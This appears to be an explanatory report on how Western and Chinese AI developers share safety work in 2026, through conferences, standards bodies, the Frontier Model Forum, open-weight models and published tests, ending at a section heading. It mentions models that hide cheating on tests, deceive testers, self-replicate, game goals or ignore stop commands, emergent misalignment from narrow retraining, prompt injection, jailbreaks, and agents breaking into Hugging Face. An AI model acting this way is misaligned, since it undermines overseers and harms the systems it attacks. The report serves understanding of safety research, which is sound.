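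It is hard to say how many Chinese researchers stayed away from NeurIPS. The high Chinese share at ICLR doesn't tell us, because researchers had submitted those papers months before the dispute began. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is a better comparison. The China Computer Federation had downgraded it from its top category, yet Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers to it in 2026, over 60 per cent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). So a society's disapproval doesn't necessarily stop people from submitting. The NeurIPS boycott was more political, though, and may have worried researchers more.

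NeurIPS 2026 opens on 6 December, so there are no attendance figures yet, but Chinese participation has clearly not collapsed. Liu Tieyan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give the first invited talk in Sydney. He is the first person working at a university or institute in mainland China to speak alone on the main stage, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). The next morning, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind will speak in the same hall about making AI agents follow human values.

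### Visas and the choice of venue

The large conferences have moved much of their activity out of the United States. In 2026 AAAI met in Singapore, ICLR in Rio de Janeiro and ICML in Seoul. NeurIPS tried a second site in Mexico City in 2025, alongside its main meeting in San Diego, according to IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025 conference summary trends* (2025). The second site gave people who couldn't get an American visa somewhere else to present their work. For 2026 NeurIPS chose Sydney as the main site, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta.

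Chinese researchers can also have trouble getting visas for conferences outside the United States. When IJCAI met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026, China had the most registrations, with 669, or 26 per cent. But Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than the registrations suggested. An Bo, one of the organisers, said that strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. IJCAI counted registrations but did not analyse who arrived, so the number of refusals is unknown. Some Chinese AI specialists also need their government's approval to travel.

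Having three sites also makes any two people less likely to meet. NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed a place for one author per accepted paper, at the site where the organisers had assigned the poster. Everyone else had to register with the general public. The organisers took authors' preferences into account, but the meetings overlap, and each has its own workshops. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta.

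Suppose a researcher at Alibaba and one at OpenAI have both written papers on how models deceive their testers. In 2019 they would have been in the same hall. In 2026 the Alibaba researcher will probably choose Sydney, because getting an American visa is uncertain, while the OpenAI researcher may choose Atlanta because it is closer. A Chinese citizen working in California has another reason to choose Atlanta, since going abroad may mean applying for a new visa to return. The extra sites let more people take part, but they may separate the people with the most to say to each other.

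### What people learn in a corridor

Papers usually describe methods that worked. Suppose a laboratory spends two months training its model not to cheat on programming tests, and finds that the model cheats as often as before but hides it better. The laboratory may never write this up. NeurIPS accepts papers on negative results but warns authors that the bar is high, and few companies want to publicize that their model learned to hide its cheating. A competitor who hears about it over coffee can avoid the same mistake and check whether its own model is hiding its cheating too.

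Researchers also learn names when they meet. Concordia AI noted that ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026. If an American developer's agents broke into ByteDance's network, the American engineers would want to know who in that department answers the phone at night and whether that person can get a server switched off. A paper's author list rarely helps, because the people who write about safety are often not the ones who can stop a release.

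The third thing, whether a company takes a risk seriously, is harder to put in writing. A Chinese developer may have signed a pledge to manage frontier risks while its staff say in private that they treat safety as a matter of following government rules, as several told Graylin. Staff at American companies could be equally frank about their own frameworks. An outsider who has heard a few such answers can judge a company's next public statement much better.

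Private answers can also mislead, even when the speaker is honest. At WAIC 2026, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had put no pressure on them to close their models, although officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the best ones. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the laboratories might not have known, that officials might still have been arguing among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed models.

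### What staff have to do before they go

American research-security rules apply mainly to organisations that take federal research money, so they mostly affect universities. White House guidelines from July 2024 required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year to train staff in the risks of foreign travel, and staff on some projects must also report their trips. An engineer at a company without such funding still has to follow export law and the employer's rules on travel and secrecy, which companies seldom publish.

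Chinese officials have reportedly asked some AI specialists to say whom they met abroad, so the Chinese government may learn of a friendly conversation with a Western engineer.

Researchers avoid even some contact that the rules allow. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that American researchers were unsure whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university was very careful with Chinese colleagues for fear of attracting attention, even though all of the professor's research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the professor said.

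## Do the companies sit in the same industry bodies and standards committees?

Western and Chinese AI companies belong to several of the same industry bodies, and their engineers help write some of the same standards. Most of this shared work concerns software and ordinary security. The main industry channel for warnings about dangerous capabilities is the Frontier Model Forum, and all six of its members are American.

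| Body | Western developers | Chinese companies | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Confidential warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Partnership on AI | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the founders | Baidu, 2018 to 2020 | Good practice and ethics |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Huawei, Lenovo, Alibaba, Ant Group | Open protocols for AI agents |
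| PyTorch Foundation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon, Ant Group | Software for training and running models |
| MLCommons | Google, Meta, Microsoft | Alibaba and Baidu among the founding members | Speed and safety tests |
| C2PA | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | ByteDance, through TikTok | Labels showing how images and videos were made |

### The Frontier Model Forum

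OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, including details of people trying to break into or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

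By February 2026, members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three conditions for companies to join, none of which mentions nationality. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, which includes publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing severe risks, supporting outside research, and having review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

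Several Chinese companies could probably pass the Frontier Model Forum's capability test for membership. The forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. When released, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 were each less than a year behind the best American models, so they should have beaten anything a year old.

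The safety record requirement would be harder to meet, since Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published safety frameworks in June 2026. Moonshot could cite its decision to reduce Kimi's hacking ability as evidence that its tests affect its releases, but it would still need to publish guidelines. No Chinese company has publicly said that it applied, so it is unknown how the members would treat one that met every condition.

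The forum's members would have at least one strong reason to refuse to admit a Chinese company. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. If Alibaba or Moonshot joined, the other members would have to either withhold this information or show a company accused of copying how they detect it.

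The forum said in February that it would try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but it didn't name any. xAI or Mistral would be easier to include than a Chinese company, particularly Z.ai, which is on the Entity List.

Even the six American members are unsure what they may tell each other, because export controls apply to them too and rivals that coordinate too closely can break antitrust law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the forum's executive director told Congress in June that effective sharing within the industry depended on clear guidance about both sets of rules. He was discussing security information in general, but the same guidance would help a lawyer decide what a company could send to China.

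Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order behind that plan didn't win enough support in the Trump administration. It is unclear whether foreign developers could join the new body. If they can't, Chinese companies may have to meet testing rules that their American rivals wrote.

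### Why Baidu left the Partnership on AI

Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-led AI safety body, in October 2018. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and IBM had set up the group to work out good practice with academics and ethics experts. Its director called Baidu's membership "an important step toward building a truly global partnership", CNN (2018) reported. The US and China were already in a trade war, and China had banned some of the other members' services.

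Baidu left in 2020. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), the director said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal.

The membership fee alone is a weak explanation for Baidu's departure. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, and gives Baidu's 2019 revenue as $15.4 billion. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of that. Experts blamed the growing tension between the United States and China. That tension probably mattered, though nobody has published evidence of an order from Beijing or pressure from Washington. A company cutting costs in the pandemic could also have decided that membership wasn't worth even a small fee.

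### Open-source foundations

Chinese companies have been joining American-led software foundations even as relations between the laboratories have worsened. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI agents to other programs and data.

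Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and tech360.tv described them as its first Chinese members. Alibaba followed in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). It had already banned its own staff from using Claude Code, but was evidently still willing to help run a protocol that Anthropic invented. Ant Group joined in October, in the same round as NIST, the US government's standards agency (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

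All four Chinese companies are Gold members. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a board seat that the Gold members share. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a higher tier that guarantees each of its eight members a seat, but that tier is full. The Chinese companies can therefore help write the protocols but have less say than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI over the budget and which projects to take on.

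Some of the foundation's work concerns safety. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* describes one group on how agents fail and recover and another on classifying risks and meeting regulations. Chinese and Western agents are also both vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. China's cybersecurity emergency team warned about this in March 2026. Concordia AI reported that China was drafting its own industry standard on MCP security, so Chinese and Western engineers are now trying to secure the same protocol.

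Chinese companies have more formal power in the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after the software that many developers use to train models. Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon each received a seat on its board and another on its technical council in September 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Huawei joined in 2023 and helped start a working group that connects different makers' chips to PyTorch. A Huawei director also chairs the board of a third Linux Foundation body, the LF AI & Data Foundation, and staff from Nvidia and Red Hat sit on that board, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*.

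Huawei can do this despite being on the Entity List because the code is public. The work is mostly about speed and compatibility, though at the Shanghai conference Ant Group presented a secure environment for running AI agents. Methods like that could help a developer contain an agent during a test, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Safety tests and content labels

Alibaba and Baidu were among the founding members of MLCommons, an industry group formed in 2020 and best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of harm, including chemical and biological weapons. MLCommons has since worked with a Singaporean foundation on a Chinese-language version. Alibaba's early membership doesn't mean that its staff worked on the safety test.

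MLCommons keeps the official test questions secret, which could still be useful to both sides. A neutral group that holds the questions could test an American and a Chinese model in the same way, and neither company would have to give its own questions to a rival.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for attaching a signed record to an image or video that shows how someone made or edited it. TikTok joined in 2024 and used these records to label AI images made with other companies' tools. This was practical cooperation between ByteDance and its American competitors, but it only helps people recognise AI content. China has had its own compulsory labelling standard since September 2025, so a company operating in both markets may have to support two systems.

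### How an international standard gets written

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its full members are countries, each with one vote, and company engineers take part through their national delegations. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. The committee's first chair worked for Huawei when he was appointed, and a Chinese expert led its working group on computing methods.

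A country usually starts by proposing a new standard. Two-thirds of the members that vote must approve the proposal, and several countries must promise experts. Those experts write a draft in a working group, and the national delegations then comment and vote on later versions. A full international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process often takes about three years, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 and its successor within four months of each other.

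One SC 42 document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is closely related to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Published in 2024, it covers how people can observe what an automated system is doing, take control from it and check that the handover works. It is a technical specification, which needs fewer votes than a full standard.

Suppose an engineer working on such a text knows that her company's agent ignores a stop command halfway through a long task. She can propose that testers interrupt the agent at several points instead of only at the start. The comment form has fields for the clause, the problem and the new wording. She doesn't have to say that her company's agent failed, and her employer would probably not want her to, since every delegation can read the form. Engineers from Alibaba would learn that the test is worth running, but not that they should urgently check an agent already in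 use.

Companies can take part directly in some other bodies. They can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, though governments are its main members. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States, lets companies and individuals write standards. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, led an IEEE standard on training a shared model without pooling private data.

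The clearest joint work on testing language models came from a much less established group, the World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva, which published two security standards in April 2024. Ant Group staff wrote the one on attacks against language models, and people from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta reviewed it. Nvidia and Meta staff helped write the other, and people from Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent were among its reviewers. The standards describe types of attack and ways to score them, so companies could work on them without disclosing their own test results. The academy cannot make anyone use the standards.

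### The export exception for standards work

US export law gives standards committees an advantage over private calls. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could say in committees where Huawei also sat. Some companies held back, while Huawei's engineers could keep making proposals. The listing risked giving Huawei more influence over standards that American products would have to follow. Also in May 2019, the IEEE stopped Huawei staff from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days.

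In June 2020 the US Commerce Department allowed American companies to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence when developing or revising a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exception to other organisations on the Entity List and to software. The exception covers EAR99 and other lightly controlled items, along with some encryption technology.

An American engineer could therefore explain an unpublished EAR99 test method to someone from Z.ai if both were helping to write a standard that used it. The same explanation in a private email would probably need a licence. But the exception applies only to work on the standard, so the two engineers couldn't rely on it to fix a problem in Z.ai's model. Sharing strictly controlled technology still requires a licence. The exception is also of little use for a method that has to stay secret, because the standard is meant to be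 published.

A standards committee is probably the safest place for engineers from listed and American companies to talk regularly about ordinary testing methods. They meet on fixed dates to discuss a specific text, which gives them a reason for meeting that their lawyers can accept. Few of the texts cover biological weapons or models that deceive their testers, partly because experts still disagree about how to test for these things and partly because the details could help an attacker.

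### China's own committees

China's main body for AI safety standards is the technical committee TC260. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI reported that the group's vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and people from the cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

TC260 has since published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them within the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Two of the subjects proposed for standards, agents that connect to each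 other and agents that work in teams, overlap with the Agentic AI Foundation's work on protocols.

China's industry ministry set up a separate committee in December 2024 to write standards on large models, testing and AI risk. It has 41 members, and MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) names Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and the three state telecoms operators among them.

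In principle, foreign companies can take part in Chinese standard-setting. TC260 let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft standards in 2016, and a law in force since 2020 entitles foreign-invested companies in China to equal treatment in this work. This helps Microsoft, which does business in China, much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which block Chinese users. No Western frontier developer has announced that it belongs to WG9. Concordia AI has joined the group and works regularly with foreign safety researchers. It could at least explain to them what the committee is writing.

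At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for work on ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Alibaba could then show a foreign regulator or customer the result of a test done in China, and an American company could use American test results in China. The two sides would first have to agree on how to run and score the tests, and each would need to see enough of the evidence to trust results from the other's laboratories.

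## How do safety methods cross through papers and open weights?

Safety methods cross between Western and Chinese developers through papers, test sets and models that anyone can download. Alibaba drew on American designs when it built its safety filter, and Western researchers study how models go wrong by retraining Alibaba's models. Neither side needs the other's cooperation to do this, but methods can take a year or two to cross, and companies leave most of their failures and anything that would help an attacker out of what they publish.

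### From Meta's filter to Alibaba's

A safety filter, or guard model, is a separate model that reads a user's request and the chatbot's answer and flags harmful text. Meta published an influential one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Google later released ShieldGemma, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released WildGuard. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) names all three as predecessors and largely follows WildGuard's choice of English tests.

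Alibaba also improved on the design. Earlier filters sorted text into safe and unsafe, but companies disagree about borderline cases, so Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label. To find such cases, the engineers split their 1.19 million training examples in half, trained a strict filter and a lenient filter on the first half, and had both label the second. They marked an example as controversial when the two filters disagreed. Another version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so a company can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

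The scores below are averages over seven English tests of harmful requests. A filter scores 100 if it catches every harmful request and flags no harmless ones.

| Filter | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Meta | 79.4 |
| WildGuard, 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | Researchers led from Carnegie Mellon University | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, better setting for each test | Alibaba | 90.0 |
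| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict throughout | Alibaba | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, lenient throughout | Alibaba | 86.3 |

Alibaba reports an average of 90.0, which it gets by treating controversial requests as unsafe in some tests and safe in others. Using either setting for every test lowers the average to about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's, so Alibaba's lead over American filters is smaller than it looks. Switching settings is still defensible, because the tests differ in what they count as unsafe and a customer would also choose a setting to suit its own rules.

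American researchers trained PolyGuard, a safety filter, from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba later compared its own filter with it. Test data has also gone from China to the United States and back. WildGuard's tests included BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two collections of harmful and harmless answers from researchers at Peking University, and Alibaba then followed WildGuard in using both.

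Clear cases of a Western frontier developer adopting a Chinese company's safety method are harder to find. The nearest example here is the Peking University data, but that is test material from a university, and its American user was a nonprofit.

Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard in training. In 2022 Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles and its judgments serve as the reward in further training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Alibaba did the same kind of training with Qwen3Guard as the judge and replaced Anthropic's principles with its own written safety policy. It reported that the trained model became much safer and stayed about as helpful.

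A company can adopt another's safety method without adopting the values behind it. Alibaba's policy for its Qwen3Guard filter covers violence, self-harm and stolen personal data, as a Western policy would, but it also has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as demonstrably false claims about government actions, historical events or public figures. Anyone may use Qwen3Guard commercially, and a Western company that does so should check how the filter treats questions about Chinese history.

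### DeepSeek's safety evaluation

DeepSeek described its R1 model in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025. In the supplement, the company reported R1's results on public safety tests, most of them Western, including HarmBench and a set of attacks that Anthropic collected from its own red-teaming. DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer when used with DeepSeek's filtering system.

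The better result applies only where that system is running. Someone who downloads R1 gets only the weights and would have to add a filter, which a criminal has no reason to do.

DeepSeek also acknowledged that attackers could bypass R1's refusals, and that better reasoning made its harmful answers more workable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses R1 to illustrate this problem and lists peer review among the good practices for open releases. Readers abroad could repeat much of DeepSeek's evaluation, but they cannot do this with the anonymous results that CAICT publishes.

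### What Western researchers learn from Qwen

The study of emergent misalignment shows why Western researchers want the weights of Chinese models. In February 2025, a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that training a model on one narrow bad habit could make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it a chosen set of questions on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

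The purpose of the training examples mattered. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become hostile. The group also found a weaker version of the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The GPT-4o experiment relied on OpenAI's paid retraining service, which doesn't let customers look inside the model. In June 2025 a second group, led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, therefore worked mainly with Qwen2.5 models. They retrained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and encouragement of dangerous sports instead of insecure code. The retrained models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers still made sense. When the Qwen coding model was retrained on insecure code, only 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned and 67 per cent made sense. The new training data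 produced misaligned answers even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

Because the weights were available, the researchers could also look for the cause. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad answers in one retrained copy of Qwen. When they removed this pattern from other copies trained on different kinds of bad advice, those copies misbehaved much less. A developer could watch for such a pattern while training a new model.

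Chinese developers could use the same finding for free, and Alibaba has an obvious interest in it. The main doubt is whether results from a mid-sized Qwen model hold for the largest closed models. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had found comparable patterns inside GPT-4o, which suggests they do, but only OpenAI could run that check.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced the most complete Chinese version of Western dangerous-capability testing. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, along with test results for about 20 Chinese and Western models. The framework distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings. To place a model relative to these lines, testers consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities the harm would require.

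In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. It reported that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed the lower yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

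Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 422* (2025) that the findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". According to his summary, leading models beat human experts at spotting errors in biology laboratory instructions, but no model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish.

Some of the similarity comes from using the same tools. Elmgren and colleagues noted that the Shanghai team ran its tests on Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Chinese groups had previously done little work on deception or weapons. When two laboratories measure similar models with similar tests, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently. The Shanghai results still matter politically, because a Chinese official who distrusts Anthropic's warnings can read much the same ones from a state-backed Chinese laboratory.

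The laboratory has also developed its own tests. In PACEbench, a model has to attack a network of several computers without knowing which are vulnerable, link several weaknesses and get past real defences. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in late 2025 that none of seven leading models could get past the defences, and that PACEbench concluded they posed no significant real-world threat yet. That conclusion soon became outdated, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

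The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical weapons and collusion. It adds harder hacking scenarios and examines how agents can go wrong as they build up their own memory and tools. It also tests ways to reduce the risks, which makes it more useful to other developers than a list of scores.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

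Concordia AI has tracked Western and Chinese models since late 2025. Its first quarterly report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many of the tests are American, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 2 and Stanford's CyBench. The highest risk score for any model rose over the previous year by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

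The results differed more by company than by country. GPT and Claude models had low risk scores throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in hacking, biology and chemistry, and then improved. xAI's Grok had the steepest rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan had a sharp rise in biology risk.

| Test | What it measures | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 ways of getting round refusals | 40 per cent of models scored above 80; only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently |
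| SOSBench, biology | Refusal of harmful requests | 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent |
| MASK | Honesty, as an early sign of loss-of-control risk | Four models scored above 80; 30 per cent scored below 50 |

Later findings are similar for the strongest companies. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a larger set of 47 models and cites the American testing group FAR.AI, which also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break and Chinese models easiest. Without those two companies, most of the gap between the American and Chinese models disappears.

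In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. A likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse requests about pathogens and can easily count the refusals. They know much less about how to make a model honest when a lie would help it finish a task. Developers also face more pressure over misuse, because a journalist can show that a chatbot explained how to make a weapon.

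In August, after launching a new version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are compatible with the May finding. The platform weighs a model's abilities against its safety, so a much more capable model can be riskier even if it refuses more requests.

Because Concordia AI uses published tests, developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou can rerun them and dispute their scores. But developers can also train on published tests, and Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

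### Z.ai's framework and safeguards that don't last

Z.ai published its framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It only partly makes up for Z.ai's missing safety framework. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line, which is close to the Seoul stopping rule. But they address developers in general and take their red lines from the Shanghai framework, and the paper contains no promise by Z.ai to obey those red lines.

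They do describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai opened wider access through its service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework draws heavily on Western research. One method comes from an August 2025 OpenAI paper, in which engineers retrained an open-weight model for biological and hacking misuse to see how dangerous it could become. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by this worst case, so an ability tolerable in a closed model, where the developer can ban users, may be too dangerous to release in an open one.

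Most safety training doesn't survive retraining. An attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful examples, and can even get the model to write them. Retraining on harmless data may also weaken refusals by accident. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed too, in one case after researchers retrained the model on ten unrelated examples. If Alibaba copied Anthropic's refusal training perfectly and then published the weights, ordinary users would be safer, but the training would do little to stop a determined criminal.

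Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because an attacker can't restore knowledge that the model never had. Studies by Anthropic and by a group including the UK institute supported this approach in August 2025. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. It fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so they probably need this method more than Anthropic, which helped to develop it.

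### What companies don't publish

Some safety methods are hard to publish because they would also help people cause harm. A company that retrains its model to measure how well it could hack in the worst case ends up with a set of training examples and a working attack tool. The company can describe the experiment and report the score in a paper, but another laboratory needs the examples to repeat the test exactly.

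Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capabilities. Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Where the details are too risky to share, he proposes discussing general approaches to testing instead. But a developer can rarely put such figures on a method before others have tried it, and the company that gives it away bears the risk if the estimate is wrong.

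Publication is also slow. Almost two years passed between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and 15 months between OpenAI's worst-case paper and Z.ai's framework. That delay is acceptable for a general method, but a warning about a flaw in a particular model would be useless if it took that long to arrive.

It is hard to tell whether companies are publishing less about safety than before. Chinese developers appear to be publishing more, from a low starting point. The Shanghai laboratory has updated its framework and tests, Z.ai has a new framework, and in October 2026 AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their goals.

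American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation, so researchers who want to study how a strong model reasons rely more on open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese. If the Chinese government restricted the release of the country's most advanced models, as officials discussed in 2026, Western safety researchers would lose some of the best models they can study.

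## How do business deals and cloud hosting tie the companies together?

American companies run Chinese models inside their products, and American cloud providers rent the models out, but these ties involve little contact between the companies. Anyone can download the weights, so Airbnb can use Alibaba's Qwen without signing a contract or speaking to anyone at Alibaba. Microsoft tested at least one Chinese model before offering it, but there is no public sign that it sent the results to the developer. Apple's arrangement with Alibaba for iPhones in China probably involves much closer contact.

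### American products built on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating three American users of Chinese models and published their findings on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

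The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

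Price is a large part of the appeal. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025). A year later, with Congress investigating, Airbnb stressed that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads by August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Downloads only roughly measure use, because one download may serve a single student or all of Airbnb's customers.

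### Apple and Alibaba

Apple needs a Chinese partner because China has not approved any American model for public use. Chinese regulators approved Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as the reported partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). By mid-October, the regulators had also cleared Alibaba's models for use in Apple Intelligence.

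Apple had begun a trial of Alibaba-powered AI in China by 4 November, according to Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026). China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) gave December as the launch month. BMW has a similar partnership with Alibaba for cars it makes in China.

If Qwen gives a dangerous answer on an iPhone, customers will blame Apple, so Apple has a strong reason to report the fault and Alibaba a strong reason to fix it. It isn't publicly known whether the two companies exchange safety test results. Some of their shared testing probably covers political content, since Chinese regulators require companies to test for it.

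### Microsoft's business in both directions

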